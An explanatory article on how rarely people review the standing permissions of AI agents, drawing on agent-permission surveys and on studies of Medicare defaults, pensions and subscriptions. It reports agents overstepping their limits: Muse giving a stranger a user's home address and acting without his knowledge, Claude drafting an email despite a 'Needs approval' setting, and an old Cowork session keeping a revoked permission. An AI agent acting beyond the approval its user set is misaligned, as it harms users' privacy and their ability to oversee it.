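# Oversight inertia: how often people review the AI agents they have set up, and which safeguards work when they do not

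## What the user of an AI agent is expected to check

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to act on behalf of a person, its user, for example by sending email, changing files or making payments. Unlike a chatbot, which waits after each reply, an agent can work through a task for hours while nobody watches, and for that it needs access to the user's accounts. Users often grant this access as a standing permission, which lasts until somebody revokes it. Oversight inertia is the tendency to leave such permissions in place for months, whether or not the user would still choose to grant them.

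Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, is typical of these products. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the user decides which apps Muse connects to and whether it can send email or only read it, and can change its access or disconnect a service at any time. Muse runs on its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. It checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and it shows a full record of what it has done and plans to do.

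A hypothetical user, Ruth, sets up an agent like this in January. She connects her email, her calendar and a payment card, and tells the agent to ask before it sends or buys anything. In the first weeks it often asks for permission, for example to reply to the dentist or to pay $38 for a train ticket. By March she has chosen "always allow" so often that the agent handles routine mail and small purchases by itself, and she skims its summary in the evening. In June she starts a new job and adds her work calendar. In August she moves house and lets the agent write to removal firms and give them her address. It still has that permission after the move. In December the agent is working well, and Ruth has not opened the permissions page since she added her work calendar in June.

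### Four moments of oversight

Ruth could oversee her agent in four ways: choosing permissions at set-up, answering approval prompts, reading results, and reviewing the settings later. How much inertia affects each one depends on whether something prompts her to do it or she has to think of it herself.

Ruth has to decide at set-up what the agent can access, because it has no mailbox to read until she connects one. She can also be quite precise. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse's permissions distinguish reading from writing, and a user can limit them to one task, service, transaction or period of time. But Ruth makes these choices in January, when she knows least about what the agent will do with its access.

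The user also has to answer approval prompts, which ask her to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Many of these prompts include an option to stop being asked. In Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, the user can pick "Allow once", "Deny" or "Always allow", which can save a rule for matching actions. A similar button in Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, grants ongoing permission for a whole website, though Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization. Clicking such a button approves the current action and changes a setting for future ones, and people do it in the middle of doing something else. Frequent prompts can also be a problem. Meta executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, and the changing habits of coding-agent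 users illustrate this worry.

Ruth receives some results without looking for them, because Muse notifies her when something changes. To see the full record of its actions, she has to open it herself, and it shows only what Muse has already done.

In a settings review, the user takes a later look at what the agent may do, with a real choice to keep, change or withdraw those permissions. The review depends entirely on her, and nothing stops working if she skips it. In *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product it has since withdrawn, OpenAI told users to review their app permissions regularly but did not say how often.

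A user's other chances to check an agent offer little protection once a standing permission is too broad, as one early Muse user found. Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Muse had agreed to a sale, given the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent a message from Robb's account saying that he was there. Robb knew none of this. He traced the disclosure to "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first let Muse onto his Marketplace profile, where he had stored a pickup address. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address.

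Robb got no prompt because the permission covered the action, and he read the result too late. No realistic schedule of settings reviews would have helped him either, since the whole episode took a day. Reviews guard against a slower problem, where a permission that was appropriate when granted no longer is months later. Even then, they can only limit what the agent does from that point on. Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, but Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that a user cannot take back data an agent has already seen.

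### What current products offer

Two surveys from 2026 describe the controls that agents offer. One covers 21 systems, mostly research proposals, and the other covers 21 products on the market.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined 21 designs that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They then tested five commercial agents by hand: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT chat mode and ChatGPT agent mode. Using new test accounts, they gave an agent access to a Gmail account or a folder, asked it to do tasks under each available setting, then revoked the access and checked whether the agent had lost it. That last step is close to what a user does in a settings review.

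Only six of the 21 research designs clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those six allow changes only between sessions, which does not help with an agent that runs for weeks. Two other designs update their rules from the user's past answers and give the user no way to prevent or reverse the update. Commercial agents did better, with exceptions. Once Claude Cowork had permission to read or delete files in a folder, the user could not withdraw it inside the app. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session kept it and could use it again if reopened. The only permanent remedies Michael and Roesner found were the operating system's controls, where these exist, and uninstalling the app.

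A user who checks the settings page can also be misled, because the page may not match what the agent does. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Michael and Roesner watched Claude create an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected, and the browser's log marked the action as requiring no approval. They reproduced this on at least three occasions in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic.

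Products also change quickly, so a user's memory of the options becomes outdated. In early summer Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that its permissions covered, with no way to grant it in advance. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* now lists four levels, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", and some personal accounts have an "Always allow" button on the prompt itself. OpenAI also warns that changing a permission doesn't disconnect the app or revoke access that the user has already granted at the provider. If Ruth moved her mail app from "Allow all actions" back to "Always ask", ChatGPT would ask for her approval more often but stay connected to her mailbox. To end the connection, she would have to disconnect the account separately.

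*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 systems for coding, computer use and enterprise work. As of April 2026, 16 of them let people set boundaries, such as which folders, tools or networks the agent may touch, 15 had approval prompts, and 14 let people write rules for the agent's behavior. These numbers come from public documents, so they show that the controls exist, but not whether anyone uses them.

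Wang and colleagues found that permissions mostly widen: each "always allow" adds to what the agent may do, and hardly anything reduces it. They credit only two systems, OpenClaw and the administrator policy in the coding tool Cursor, with any means of narrowing an agent's scope. This seems to conflict with Michael and Roesner's finding that most commercial agents let users revise permissions later. But the two teams looked at partly different products, and Wang and colleagues probably did not count a disconnect button deep in a menu as narrowing. Wang and colleagues also remark that users rarely narrow permissions they have widened. That is plausible, but it is only their impression, since they ran no user study.

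Some deployed products now let a language model alone decide whether an individual action is safe, so Wang and colleagues' claim that no deployed system does this no longer holds as they stated it. Michael and Roesner saw Claude do this for the email draft, and Codex has an optional setting under which a model reviews the agent's actions. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* describes an automated review of each action, after which most actions run without asking the user. These products still have human controls, but for many individual actions the model alone decides, and the user influences the decision only through settings she chose some time ago.

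### Why people leave a setting alone

By December, Ruth has left her agent's permissions unchanged for months. She may be content, meaning that she would choose the same settings again if asked. She may be inattentive, meaning that she has not considered whether to change them. Or she may have considered it and wanted different settings, but found the change too much trouble. The time, effort or money that a change takes for someone who has considered it is called a switching cost. For an agent, this includes finding the right menu, working out whether to change a permission or a connection, and dealing with a new round of prompts afterwards.

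The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A contented user needs no help. A reminder may work on an inattentive user, but it will only annoy one who already knows what she wants and is put off by the menus. A one-click "revoke" button helps her, but not someone who never opens the page.

Inaction looks the same in all three cases. By default, the permission stays if the person does nothing, so the company's records show only an unchanged setting. Suppose that 1% of users change a permission in a given month. Perhaps half of all users reviewed their settings and 2% of those wanted something else, which would suggest that most users are content. Or perhaps only 1% reviewed them and all of those made a change, in which case many of the other 99% might object if they looked. The records are consistent with both explanations. Counting visits to the settings page would help a little,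 although some people open the page without considering a change and others consider one without opening the page. To separate the causes properly, a researcher needs an intervention that affects only one of them, such as a reminder that doesn't make the change any easier.

Before the buyer arrived, Robb would have said sincerely that he was happy with his settings, but he was wrong about what they were. A survey that asks users whether they are satisfied would still count him as satisfied.

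Inattention also tends to go unnoticed while things go well. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 695 documented incidents and found that what a person could see, stop or undo depended on how much the agent did before the user was next involved. In some incidents with highly autonomous agents, supervision had lapsed while the system still performed as expected. Incident databases collect failures, so they cannot show how many users have stopped checking without coming to harm.

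### The review rate

The review rate, λ (lambda), is the probability that a user carries out a settings review in a given month. It can be used to compare users, products and habits. A review counts even if the user changes nothing, so the share of users who change a setting in a month is usually smaller than λ. That share equals λ multiplied by the share of reviews that end in a change.

If λ is the same every month, the arithmetic is short. The chance that a user gets through one month without a review is 1 − λ. The chance of getting through two is (1 − λ) × (1 − λ), and after t months the share of users who have not reviewed is

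(1 − λ)^t.

Let W be the average wait, in months, until the first review. The wait lasts at least one month. With probability 1 − λ, the user does no review in that month, and the average remaining wait is again W. So W = 1 + (1 − λ)W, which gives W = 1/λ.

Suppose, for illustration, that each user has a 5% chance of reviewing the agent in any month (λ = 0.05). The average wait for a review is then 1/0.05 = 20 months. After a year, about 54% of users (0.95^12) have still not reviewed the agent, and after two years 29% have not. Economists have measured a quantity similar to λ for paid subscriptions.

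The formula assumes that λ is the same in every month and for every user. Real review rates probably rise when something draws attention to the agent, such as a news story or an unexpected charge, and fall as the novelty wears off. The formula also assumes that the chance of a review is independent of past behavior, so a user who has not looked for eleven months is as likely to look in the twelfth as one who set up the agent yesterday. In practice, the first user is probably someone who rarely checks settings, and so is less likely to look.

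When users differ in λ, applying (1 − λ)^t to their starting average underestimates the share who have not reviewed after the first month. If half the users have λ = 0.10 and the other half λ = 0, the first-month average is still 0.05, but 64% have not reviewed after a year, compared with the 54% that the simple formula gives. After two years the figures are 54% and 29%. The gap arises because users with λ = 0.10 leave the group as they review, so those remaining are increasingly people who never will. In this example the average wait for a review is infinite because half the users never review.

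## Medicare drug plans: people who kept a randomly assigned default

Someone who leaves a setting alone for years may have chosen it well, but that explanation is much weaker if the setting was assigned at random. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over, randomly assigns drug plans to many of its poorest members. In *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023) used records from 2007 to 2015 to study what these members did with their assigned plans.

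### How the lottery works

Private insurers sell Medicare's drug coverage, and the government pays the whole premium of certain plans for people on low incomes. Members pay almost the same amount per prescription in all of these free plans, a few dollars, but the plans differ mainly in which drugs they cover. In the study's sample from New York and Texas, the average free plan covered 60% of the drugs a person was already taking. For the rest, people had to pay full price, take something else or change plans.

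A few months before a person on a low income turns 65, Medicare randomly picks one of the free plans in her region and writes to tell her which. If she does nothing, Medicare enrolls her in it. She can pick another plan before coverage starts, or switch later at the start of any month.

Only 16% of new members opted out of their assigned plan before coverage began, and after five years 45% had made an active choice of plan. Preference for the assigned plan explains little of this inertia. Most members had at least five free plans to choose from, and with five plans, random assignment gives one person in five their favorite. Even if all of those people stayed on purpose, 64% of new members began coverage in an assigned plan that was not their favorite.

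Some people who kept their default may not have cared which plan they had, because several plans covered their drugs equally well. But people with more to gain from choosing were not much more active. Even among the sickest members, no more than half made a choice within five years.

These figures count choices rather than reviews, so a member who compared all the plans and kept the one Medicare assigned her appears passive. A later section allows for this when converting the figures into a monthly review rate.

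### What happened when the default changed

The opt-out figures don't show whether members stayed to avoid the disruption of a new plan. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues tested this using a rule that sometimes makes switching the default. Each year Medicare sets its subsidy in each region from the average of the premiums insurers submit, and a plan whose premium is above the subsidy is no longer free. Medicare moves the members it had placed in that plan to another randomly chosen free plan, unless they ask to stay and pay the difference or pick a plan themselves. Medicare still makes these moves every year, according to *Reassignment*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

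Insurers cannot know exactly where the cutoff will fall, so members of plans just below it should resemble members of plans just above it. Fewer than 1% of members below the cutoff, where the default was to stay, changed plans between December and January, compared with about 97% of those above it, where the default was to move. Medicare moved almost all of them, since active switching rose by only 2.4 percentage points. Within the next year, 0.5% of the reassigned members returned to their old plan.

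If members had been staying put to avoid disruption, many would have paid a few dollars a month to stay. Some may have been unwilling to pay anything. Members who had originally chosen their own plan, and so kept the same default, also left more often once their plan stopped being free. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues estimate from these members' behavior that price explains at most a quarter of the effect.

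The result still does not rule out every switching cost. Staying took a phone call, and someone who puts off phone calls will go along with either default. A study would have to vary how much people gain by calling to separate that reluctance from inattention.

### Do people pay more attention when more is at stake?

The lottery also provides this variation, because some reassigned members were assigned a plan that covered most of their drugs and others one that covered few. For each member, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues ranked the available free plans by the share of her previous prescriptions each plan covered, then divided the ranking into fifths. Every member had the same chance of being assigned a plan from the worst fifth, regardless of health.

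The table compares the best and worst random plan assignments. It shows both outcomes relative to similar members whose plans stayed free. The "most exposed" are the 10% of members for whom the available plans differed most.

| Members | Plan drawn | Change in drug spending | Chose for themselves within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reassigned | Best-fitting fifth | −2.5% | 5.0% |
| All reassigned | Worst-fitting fifth | −13.2% | 7.3% |
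| Most exposed | Best-fitting fifth | About zero | 3.4% |
| Most exposed | Worst-fitting fifth | −30.0% | 7.6% |

Members randomly assigned the worst default plans were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose their own plan than members assigned the best ones, although their drug spending fell about five times as much. Their spending fell 12.6%, compared with 4.3% for all other reassigned members.

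Attention rose a little with the stakes. The share of people who acted more than doubled from 3.4% among those with the most to lose, but over 92% of that group still did nothing. The 92% figure matters for designing any safeguard that depends on people noticing.

Medicare announced each move by letter in the fall. By December 2011 it was also sending a second letter, reproduced in CMS's *Introduction to the ACA Formulary Reassignment Notice* (2011), that listed the member's drugs, showed whether the new plan would cover each one, and included a reminder that she could switch at any time. Members also found out at the pharmacy when the plan refused a prescription. But the first letter may have encouraged some people to do nothing. The sample in CMS's *Introduction to the Reassignment Notice* (2023) includes the sentence "You don't have to do anything" under the option to accept the new plan,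 and a member could reasonably take Medicare's pick as advice.

Drug spending is also an imperfect measure of harm, and it probably overstates the harm to many members. Some members probably moved to a cheaper drug that worked just as well. If every drug in a therapeutic class were a perfect substitute for the others, the loss in the worst-fitting plans would shrink from 12.6% to 4.8%. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues treat 4.8% as a lower bound, since drugs in the same class often differ in important ways. The true loss lies somewhere between the two figures.

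### Friction or a mental gap

Brot-Goldberg and colleagues use these results to compare two families of explanation. In a "frictional" model, a person weighs the gain from choosing against the cost of doing so. If v* is the value of the plan she would choose, v_d the value of the default and c the cost of choosing, she acts when

v* − v_d ≥ c.

The cost c includes switching costs and the effort of paying attention. In a "mental gap" model, whether an enrollee acts depends on something unrelated to the gain, such as whether she remembers or knows she is allowed to switch.

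The models differ in how much a person can lose by keeping a default. Suppose someone dislikes choosing a plan as much as losing $50. Under the frictional model, she will keep a default that costs her $40 but not one that costs her $500, so her loss is limited. A person with a mental gap may keep either default for as long as the gap lasts.

People responded only weakly to the stakes, which favors the mental gap over friction as an explanation. A frictional model can still fit the numbers, but only if friction varied strangely from person to person. The worst plan assignment cost the most exposed members about $1,112 a year in drugs, and returning to their old plan would have cost at most $72 in premiums. If they valued the drugs at full price, the 92.4% who did nothing must each have faced friction equivalent to at least $1,040. Another 3.4% faced almost none, since they acted even when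 they had nothing to lose, which leaves only 4.2% in between. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues find this implausible but admit they cannot rule it out. The dollar figure is the weakest part of the argument, because a person who pays $4 for a drug may not value it at the hundreds of dollars her insurer pays.

Their other test doesn't need a dollar value. If each person's friction is fixed and nearly always either tiny or huge, the same people should choose every time and the rest never should. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues observed two decisions by each of 32,852 members whose plans closed, which forced a new assignment on everyone, including those who had originally chosen the plan. Fixed frictions predicted that about 4% would choose on one occasion and not the other, but 26.5% did. Only about a quarter of the members who had actively chosen the closing plan chose its replacement, compared with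 7.7% of previously passive members.

### Attention that comes and goes

To measure how much of this variation lies between people and how much within them, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues gave each member an attention score on each occasion:

attention = lasting personal level + temporary shock.

A member makes a choice when her score is above zero. The researchers cannot see the scores, but they can estimate how much each part of the score must vary to produce the observed pattern of choices. About one-third of the variance came from lasting differences between people and two-thirds from temporary shocks. Age, sex, race and health together explained only about 3%.

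The same person may act on one occasion and not on the next, so this does not mean that two-thirds of people are inattentive. In the fitted model, a member of average attentiveness would make a choice on about 16% of such occasions, one more attentive than five-sixths of members on about 38%, and one less attentive than five-sixths on about 4%. These differences are large, but smaller than in the earlier example where half of all users never review their agent. Inattentive members are also hard to identify in advance.

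The "temporary" shocks could include slow changes, such as failing memory or a daughter who starts handling the paperwork, because the two decisions were typically two or three years apart. The shocks may not be purely random either. Members can switch in any month, but those who choose usually do so during the annual enrollment season, when advertisements and reminders are common. Yet most people who get a reminder still don't act, so Brot-Goldberg and colleagues suspect that many members also misunderstand their options. A letter about coverage does little for members who think they have to take the plan they are given.

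### Pension savers are less passive

Research on American workplace pensions once suggested that people were similarly passive. In a 401(k), an employer-sponsored retirement account, employees save part of each paycheck and the employer often matches contributions. In *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) recall their early finding that automatic enrollment at one large company raised participation from 37% to 86% among employees with 3 to 15 months of service.

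Several of the same economists have since lowered their estimate of how much such defaults raise saving. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared about 62,000 employees hired in the year after the change with 56,000 hired in the year before. In the long run, automatic enrollment alone raised saving by 0.6% of income, adding automatic increases to existing enrollment raised it by 0.2%, and introducing both raised it by 0.8%.

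Only part of the shortfall comes from people making active choices about their contributions. At the four firms that introduced enrollment alone, extrapolating from the first year gives an effect of 2.2% of income. Beshears and colleagues explain that this falls to 1.8% over five years because employees who had to sign up for themselves gradually did so. A further drop to 1.5% occurs because people who leave a job early often forfeit some of their employer's contributions. The largest drop, to 0.6%, comes from withdrawals when people change jobs.

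The catching up is evidence against extreme passivity, but the forfeited contributions are not, since they follow from leaving the job. Only some of the withdrawals were active choices. During the study period, an employer could close a former employee's account if it held less than $1,000 and mail her a check, so some people lost their retirement savings by doing nothing. Employees with larger balances decided for themselves, and for balances of $10,000 to $20,000 they still withdrew about 35% of the money as cash.

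Active choices matter more for automatic increases, which raise an employee's contribution by 1% of pay each year unless she opts out. Only 40% of employees at five firms accepted the first increase. Across 21 plans, acceptance was 43% at the first increase and 29% by the third. An influential earlier study reported about 85%, but it mostly counted people who had not yet opted out before the first increase was due.

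Not all of the remaining 60% opted out. Choi and colleagues include in that group anyone whose contribution did not rise by one point, even employees who were already saving at or above the level where the automatic increases stop. At one firm only 17% accepted, but 43% of employees below that level did. At two others, 31% of employees below it accepted, so refusal was common there. Acceptance is higher, at 63%, in plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company. At the two firms that added increases to existing enrollment, the estimated effect falls from about 1.8% of income to 0.6% before withdrawals are counted, mainly because so few people accepted.

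Pension savers were far more active than the Medicare members. At the firms with only automatic enrollment, about half of the employees who stayed five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice after their fourth month. In the Medicare data, fewer than half of members made even one choice in five years. The savers were younger, in their thirties on average when hired, and could see the deduction in every paycheck. Either difference might explain the gap, though neither study tests this.

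The pension research also suggests that friction plays a larger role. In a survey described by Beshears and colleagues, 68% of employees at a large company felt that they saved too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. These employees had thought about saving more and still did not act. At two other employers, a simplified form with a preselected contribution raised participation among non-savers by 10 to 20 percentage points. Because the form also reminded people that the plan existed, the increase cannot be attributed to reduced friction alone, but it does show that passive people can be moved to act when the choice is made easier.

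Choi and colleagues did not randomly vary how much each saver stood to lose, so their work does not overturn the finding about stakes. It does change the estimate of how often people act, and it suggests that the rate depends heavily on the setting.

### What carries over to AI agents

The Medicare percentages do not transfer directly to Ruth, the hypothetical user from the previous section. She chose her agent and its permissions herself, so in January they probably suited her far better than randomly assigned ones would have. She also uses the agent every day, while the reassigned Medicare members were 77 on average, had low incomes and had never asked for their plan. In these respects she is more like the pension savers, and she would probably review her settings more often than the Medicare members did.

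Other differences suggest the opposite. A refused prescription or a smaller paycheck is hard to miss, but an overly broad permission has no visible effect until the agent misuses it. Ruth's agent can still write to removal firms months after her move, and she sees no sign of this in her daily use.

The finding about stakes probably applies to AI agents too, at least when losses are slow or hidden. It would be unwise to assume that users will check an agent with access to their bank account much more often than one that only reads their calendar. A sudden shock may prompt them to act, but only after the harm has happened. Matt Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps after a stranger turned up at his home, and Brot-Goldberg and colleagues say they cannot rule out a response to threats far larger than those in their data.

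The most important finding for product design is that the same people who stayed in a plan when staying was automatic left it when leaving was automatic. If an agent's permissions expired unless the user renewed them, many would probably lapse, including some that the user still needed, just as some Medicare members lost coverage for drugs they were still taking.

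## Subscriptions: what people do when their payment card is replaced

A subscription renews every month until the subscriber cancels, so a company can go on charging people who no longer want it. When the bank sends a subscriber a new card, the default usually reverses, because the company can no longer charge the old card and the subscription ends unless she enters the new details. Many people leave at that point, much as the Medicare members left their plans when leaving became automatic.

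*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses card replacements to estimate how often American subscribers actively decide whether to keep paying. This rate is closely related to the review rate λ, and the paper uses the same letter for it.

### A sudden drop at ten services

The data come from a large US payment card network and run from August 2017 to December 2021. Einav and colleagues picked ten services with at least 500,000 monthly subscribers in the data, in fields such as entertainment, home security and newspapers. Their agreement with the network forbids them to name the services, so they call them A to J. The final sample contains about 635,000 subscriptions for which the card changed 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. Cards change because they expire or are lost or stolen, which has little to do with how much the owner values the subscription.

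In an ordinary month, the services lost an average of 2% of their original subscribers. Around a card replacement, they lost 8% a month for two months. The true increase is probably sharper, because the researchers could not date each replacement exactly and had to spread it over two months. The increase occurred at every service and was about as large after 18 months as after 6.

A subscription moved to another card would look like a cancellation in these data. Most people kept using the replaced card, though. Transactions on these cards fell from 44.2 a month to 36.8 but recovered to 42.1 two months later, and purchases of groceries and gas recovered completely. A few people may still have moved just the subscription. Some departures were also temporary, since about 20% of the accounts that stopped paying a service for two months or more came back to it during the 25 months of observation.

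### Two models of the same behavior

In the first model, subscribers stay because they are inattentive. Let v be the value of the service to a subscriber in a given month, minus its price. She signs up when v is positive, and afterwards v changes from month to month:

v_t = ρ v_{t−1} + ε_t.

Here ε_t is a random shock and ρ (rho) determines how long her original opinion lasts. If ρ is 1, nothing pulls her opinion back, and only the shocks change it. If ρ is 0.8, a fifth of it fades every month. The average value of v at sign-up, η (eta), also matters, because a service whose subscribers were barely persuaded at the start will soon have many who want to leave. Each month then goes as follows:

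1. The subscriber pays attention with probability λ.
2. If she pays attention, she keeps the subscription when v is above zero and cancels when it is not.
3. If she doesn't, the subscription renews, whatever v is.
4. In the month after her card changes, she always pays attention, because she has to enter the new details.

The jump comes from subscribers who no longer want the service but haven't yet canceled. Suppose that two people in a group lose interest each month and that λ is 0.18, so 18% of the unwilling subscribers cancel each month. Their number grows to about 11 and then stays level, because 18% of 11 is about two. If everyone's card changed at once, all 11 would cancel instead of the usual two.

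The size of the jump relative to ordinary losses therefore indicates λ. Service I lost hardly anyone in ordinary months but more than 30% of its subscribers when their cards changed, so its λ is only 0.045. Service G lost subscribers steadily and the new card made little difference, so its λ is 0.50.

The second model assumes that everyone pays attention every month but faces a switching cost, κ (kappa). In an ordinary month, canceling costs κ, so a subscriber leaves only if v is below −κ. When her card changes, staying costs κ, so she stays only if v is above κ.

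Suppose κ is $5 and the service costs $12 a month. Someone who values it at $9 loses $3 a month but keeps paying, because canceling would take $5 worth of effort. She leaves when her card changes. Someone who values the service at $15 also leaves, because a gain of $3 doesn't justify $5 worth of effort to renew. In this model, people who were happy with the service also leave when their card is replaced, whereas in the inattention model only those who no longer wanted it leave.

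The switching-cost model depends on subscribers looking just one month ahead. A person who expected to lose $3 every month for a year would spend $5 to stop it. The switching cost would have to be much larger to explain why forward-looking people stay.

### How often subscribers pay attention

The table lists the ten services from the least attentive subscribers to the most. Monthly losses are percentages of the original subscribers. The last two columns give each model's estimate of how much more revenue a service earns than it would without inertia.

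| Service | Loss in ordinary months | Loss around card change | λ | Extra revenue, inattention | Extra revenue, switching cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1% | 15% | 0.045 | 116% | 213% |
| D | 1% | 8% | 0.090 | 59% | 92% |
| F | 1% | 9% | 0.093 | 87% | 104% |
| H | 1% | 5% | 0.095 | 41% | 54% |
| A | 2% | 9% | 0.111 | 110% | 149% |
| E | 2% | 5% | 0.131 | 40% | 56% |
| B | 3% | 12% | 0.180 | 230% | 259% |
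| C | 3% | 5% | 0.271 | 51% | 69% |
| J | 4% | 7% | 0.288 | 125% | 190% |
| G | 3% | 5% | 0.502 | 14% | 17% |
| Average | 2% | 8% | 0.18 | 87% | 120% |

The average λ of 0.18 implies a wait of five to six months between active decisions. But service G raises that average, and half the services have a λ of about 0.11 or less, which means a wait of nine months or more. At service I the wait is 22 months.

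How much inattention costs subscribers depends partly on how quickly they stop wanting the service. Service B's subscribers are about twice as attentive as service H's, yet inertia raises B's revenue by 230% and H's by only 41%. People who join H tend to keep wanting it, while those who join B lose interest quickly. B's average subscriber pays for 14.2 months but would have left after 3.9 if she had made a choice every month. Likewise, rarely reviewing an AI agent should do little harm if the user's permissions stay suitable for years, but a great deal if they become outdated within weeks.

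It is unclear whether λ depends more on the person or on the service. Einav and colleagues compared people who subscribed to two of the services with people who subscribed to only one. If attentiveness were mainly a personal trait, λ should have been more similar across the two services among people who used both. This was true for two of the four pairs they tested. But the 1.4% of customers who had taken a cash advance on their card, an expensive way to borrow, had a lower average λ (0.14) than everyone else (0.17).

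The estimates of λ change little under several changes to the model. For example, some companies receive new card details automatically, so their customers never face a choice. When Einav and colleagues assumed that only half of subscribers had to choose after a replacement, the average λ was 0.17, but their estimate of the extra revenue rose from 87% to 208%. The revenue figures are therefore much less certain than λ.

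### Inattention or switching costs?

A replaced card makes people think about the subscription and makes leaving effortless. These effects always occur together, so they cannot be separated in the data. Both models reproduce the observed pattern well with three parameters per service. They fit equally well for half of the services, and the inattention model fits slightly better for the other half. Services with a low λ in one model have a high κ in the other, so the two sets of estimates carry almost the same information.

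Einav and colleagues nevertheless think inattention probably matters more. They cite studies of Danish mortgages and Medicare drug plans that compared the two causes directly and found that inattention had the larger effect. They also cite a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions, and the average respondent spent more than three times her first guess. They also point to advertisements for Rocket Money, an app that finds and cancels subscriptions. The ads feature customers who had forgotten hundreds of dollars' worth of subscriptions.

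The two studies that compared the causes are the best of this evidence, though neither is about subscriptions. The rest is weaker because people can underestimate their total spending and still have thought about each service, and an advertiser picks its most striking customers. The switching costs are another reason for doubt. At three services they are at least three times the average gain the model assigns to new subscribers, which is hard to believe for a task that takes a few minutes. Einav and colleagues call their evidence circumstantial and expect that both causes play a part.

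### Requiring a choice every six months

Regulators could copy the effect of a new card by making subscriptions end at regular intervals unless the customer renews. Einav and colleagues simulated this for 100,000 hypothetical subscribers to each service over ten years. The table shows the average extra revenue that remains.

| Required choice | Inattention model | Switching-cost model |
|---|---|---|
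| Never | 87% | 120% |
| Every 24 months | 80% | 110% |
| Every 12 months | 67% | 92% |
| Every 6 months | 49% | 63% |
| Every 3 months | 28% | 30% |
| Every month | 0% | 0% |

They calculate that requiring subscribers to choose every six months whether to renew would remove 45% of the extra revenue in the inattention model and 48% in the switching-cost model. Requiring a yearly choice would remove only about 23% in either model. Much of the extra revenue remains even under a six-month rule because someone who loses interest just after renewing can still pay for another five months.

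The two models have the same implications for revenue but differ on whether a required choice would make customers better off. If customers are inattentive, the choice takes little effort and stops payments they don't want. If they face switching costs, every satisfied customer has to make the effort to renew twice a year, and some will lose a service they like because renewing is too much trouble.

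The simulation also assumes that the rule would not affect prices or who signs up. The assumption about who signs up is doubtful if people know they are likely to forget to cancel.

### A newspaper trial that ends by itself

To find out whether people foresee their own inertia, researchers have to observe them before they subscribe. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain did this at a large European newspaper in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (2026). Between May and August 2018, about 1.4 million readers who reached its paywall saw a randomly chosen trial offer. Some trials became paid subscriptions unless the reader canceled, and others ended unless the reader renewed. The trials also varied in length (two to four weeks) and price (free to €0.99).

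A subscription cost the same after either kind of trial, and the price eventually rose to €34.99 a month. Renewing took one click, while canceling required a phone call, a letter, an email or a message through the website.

During the trial, both offers gave the same access for the same price, so a reader who was sure she would cancel in time had almost no reason to prefer one to the other. Yet 35% fewer readers subscribed during the trial period when the offer renewed automatically, about 22 in 10,000 compared with 34 in 10,000 without automatic renewal. By comparison, charging €0.99 instead of nothing reduced subscriptions by 9%. Miller and colleagues roughly estimate that automatic renewal put off as many readers as a €4 price increase would have.

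After the trials ended, the pattern reversed, and for several months readers who had seen the auto-renewing offer spent more days as subscribers, initially 20% to 38% more. Many of them were paying for a newspaper they did not read. In one comparison, only 49% of those whose subscription had renewed automatically visited the website in the two weeks after the trial, against 91% of those who had chosen to renew. The groups were small (85 and 75 people).

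The extra subscriptions were gone after about a year. Over the whole period, including the trial, 23% fewer readers ever subscribed in the auto-renewal groups. The newspaper still earned about 2.5 cents more per reader with automatic renewal, although the difference was no longer statistically significant from month 16. Companies therefore have some reason to prefer automatic renewal if they want revenue quickly, but should expect it to reduce the number of people who ever become customers.

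### Knowing that you will forget

Miller and colleagues then fitted a model in which some readers always cancel when they want to and the rest are inert. Each month, an inert reader who wants to cancel has a fixed probability of failing to do so. She is "sophisticated" if she knows that probability when she considers the offer, and "naive" if she believes it is zero.

About half of the readers were inert. Each month, an inert reader who wanted to end a subscription had an 81% to 85% chance of not canceling it, depending on which subscribers the researchers included. At 85%, the average wait before canceling is nearly seven months, and 38% of those who want to leave are still paying after six months. The monthly chance of canceling, 15% to 19%, is close to the average λ from the card study. But Einav and colleagues averaged λ over everyone who subscribed, while the 15% to 19% covers only inert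 readers who already want to leave. That range also reflects people who remember the subscription but keep putting off the phone call.

Between 83% and 92% of the inert readers were sophisticated, meaning they knew they would forget to cancel. They accepted an auto-renewing trial only if the offer was good enough to justify that risk. Naive readers, who did not expect to forget, made up about 4% of the population in the main estimate.

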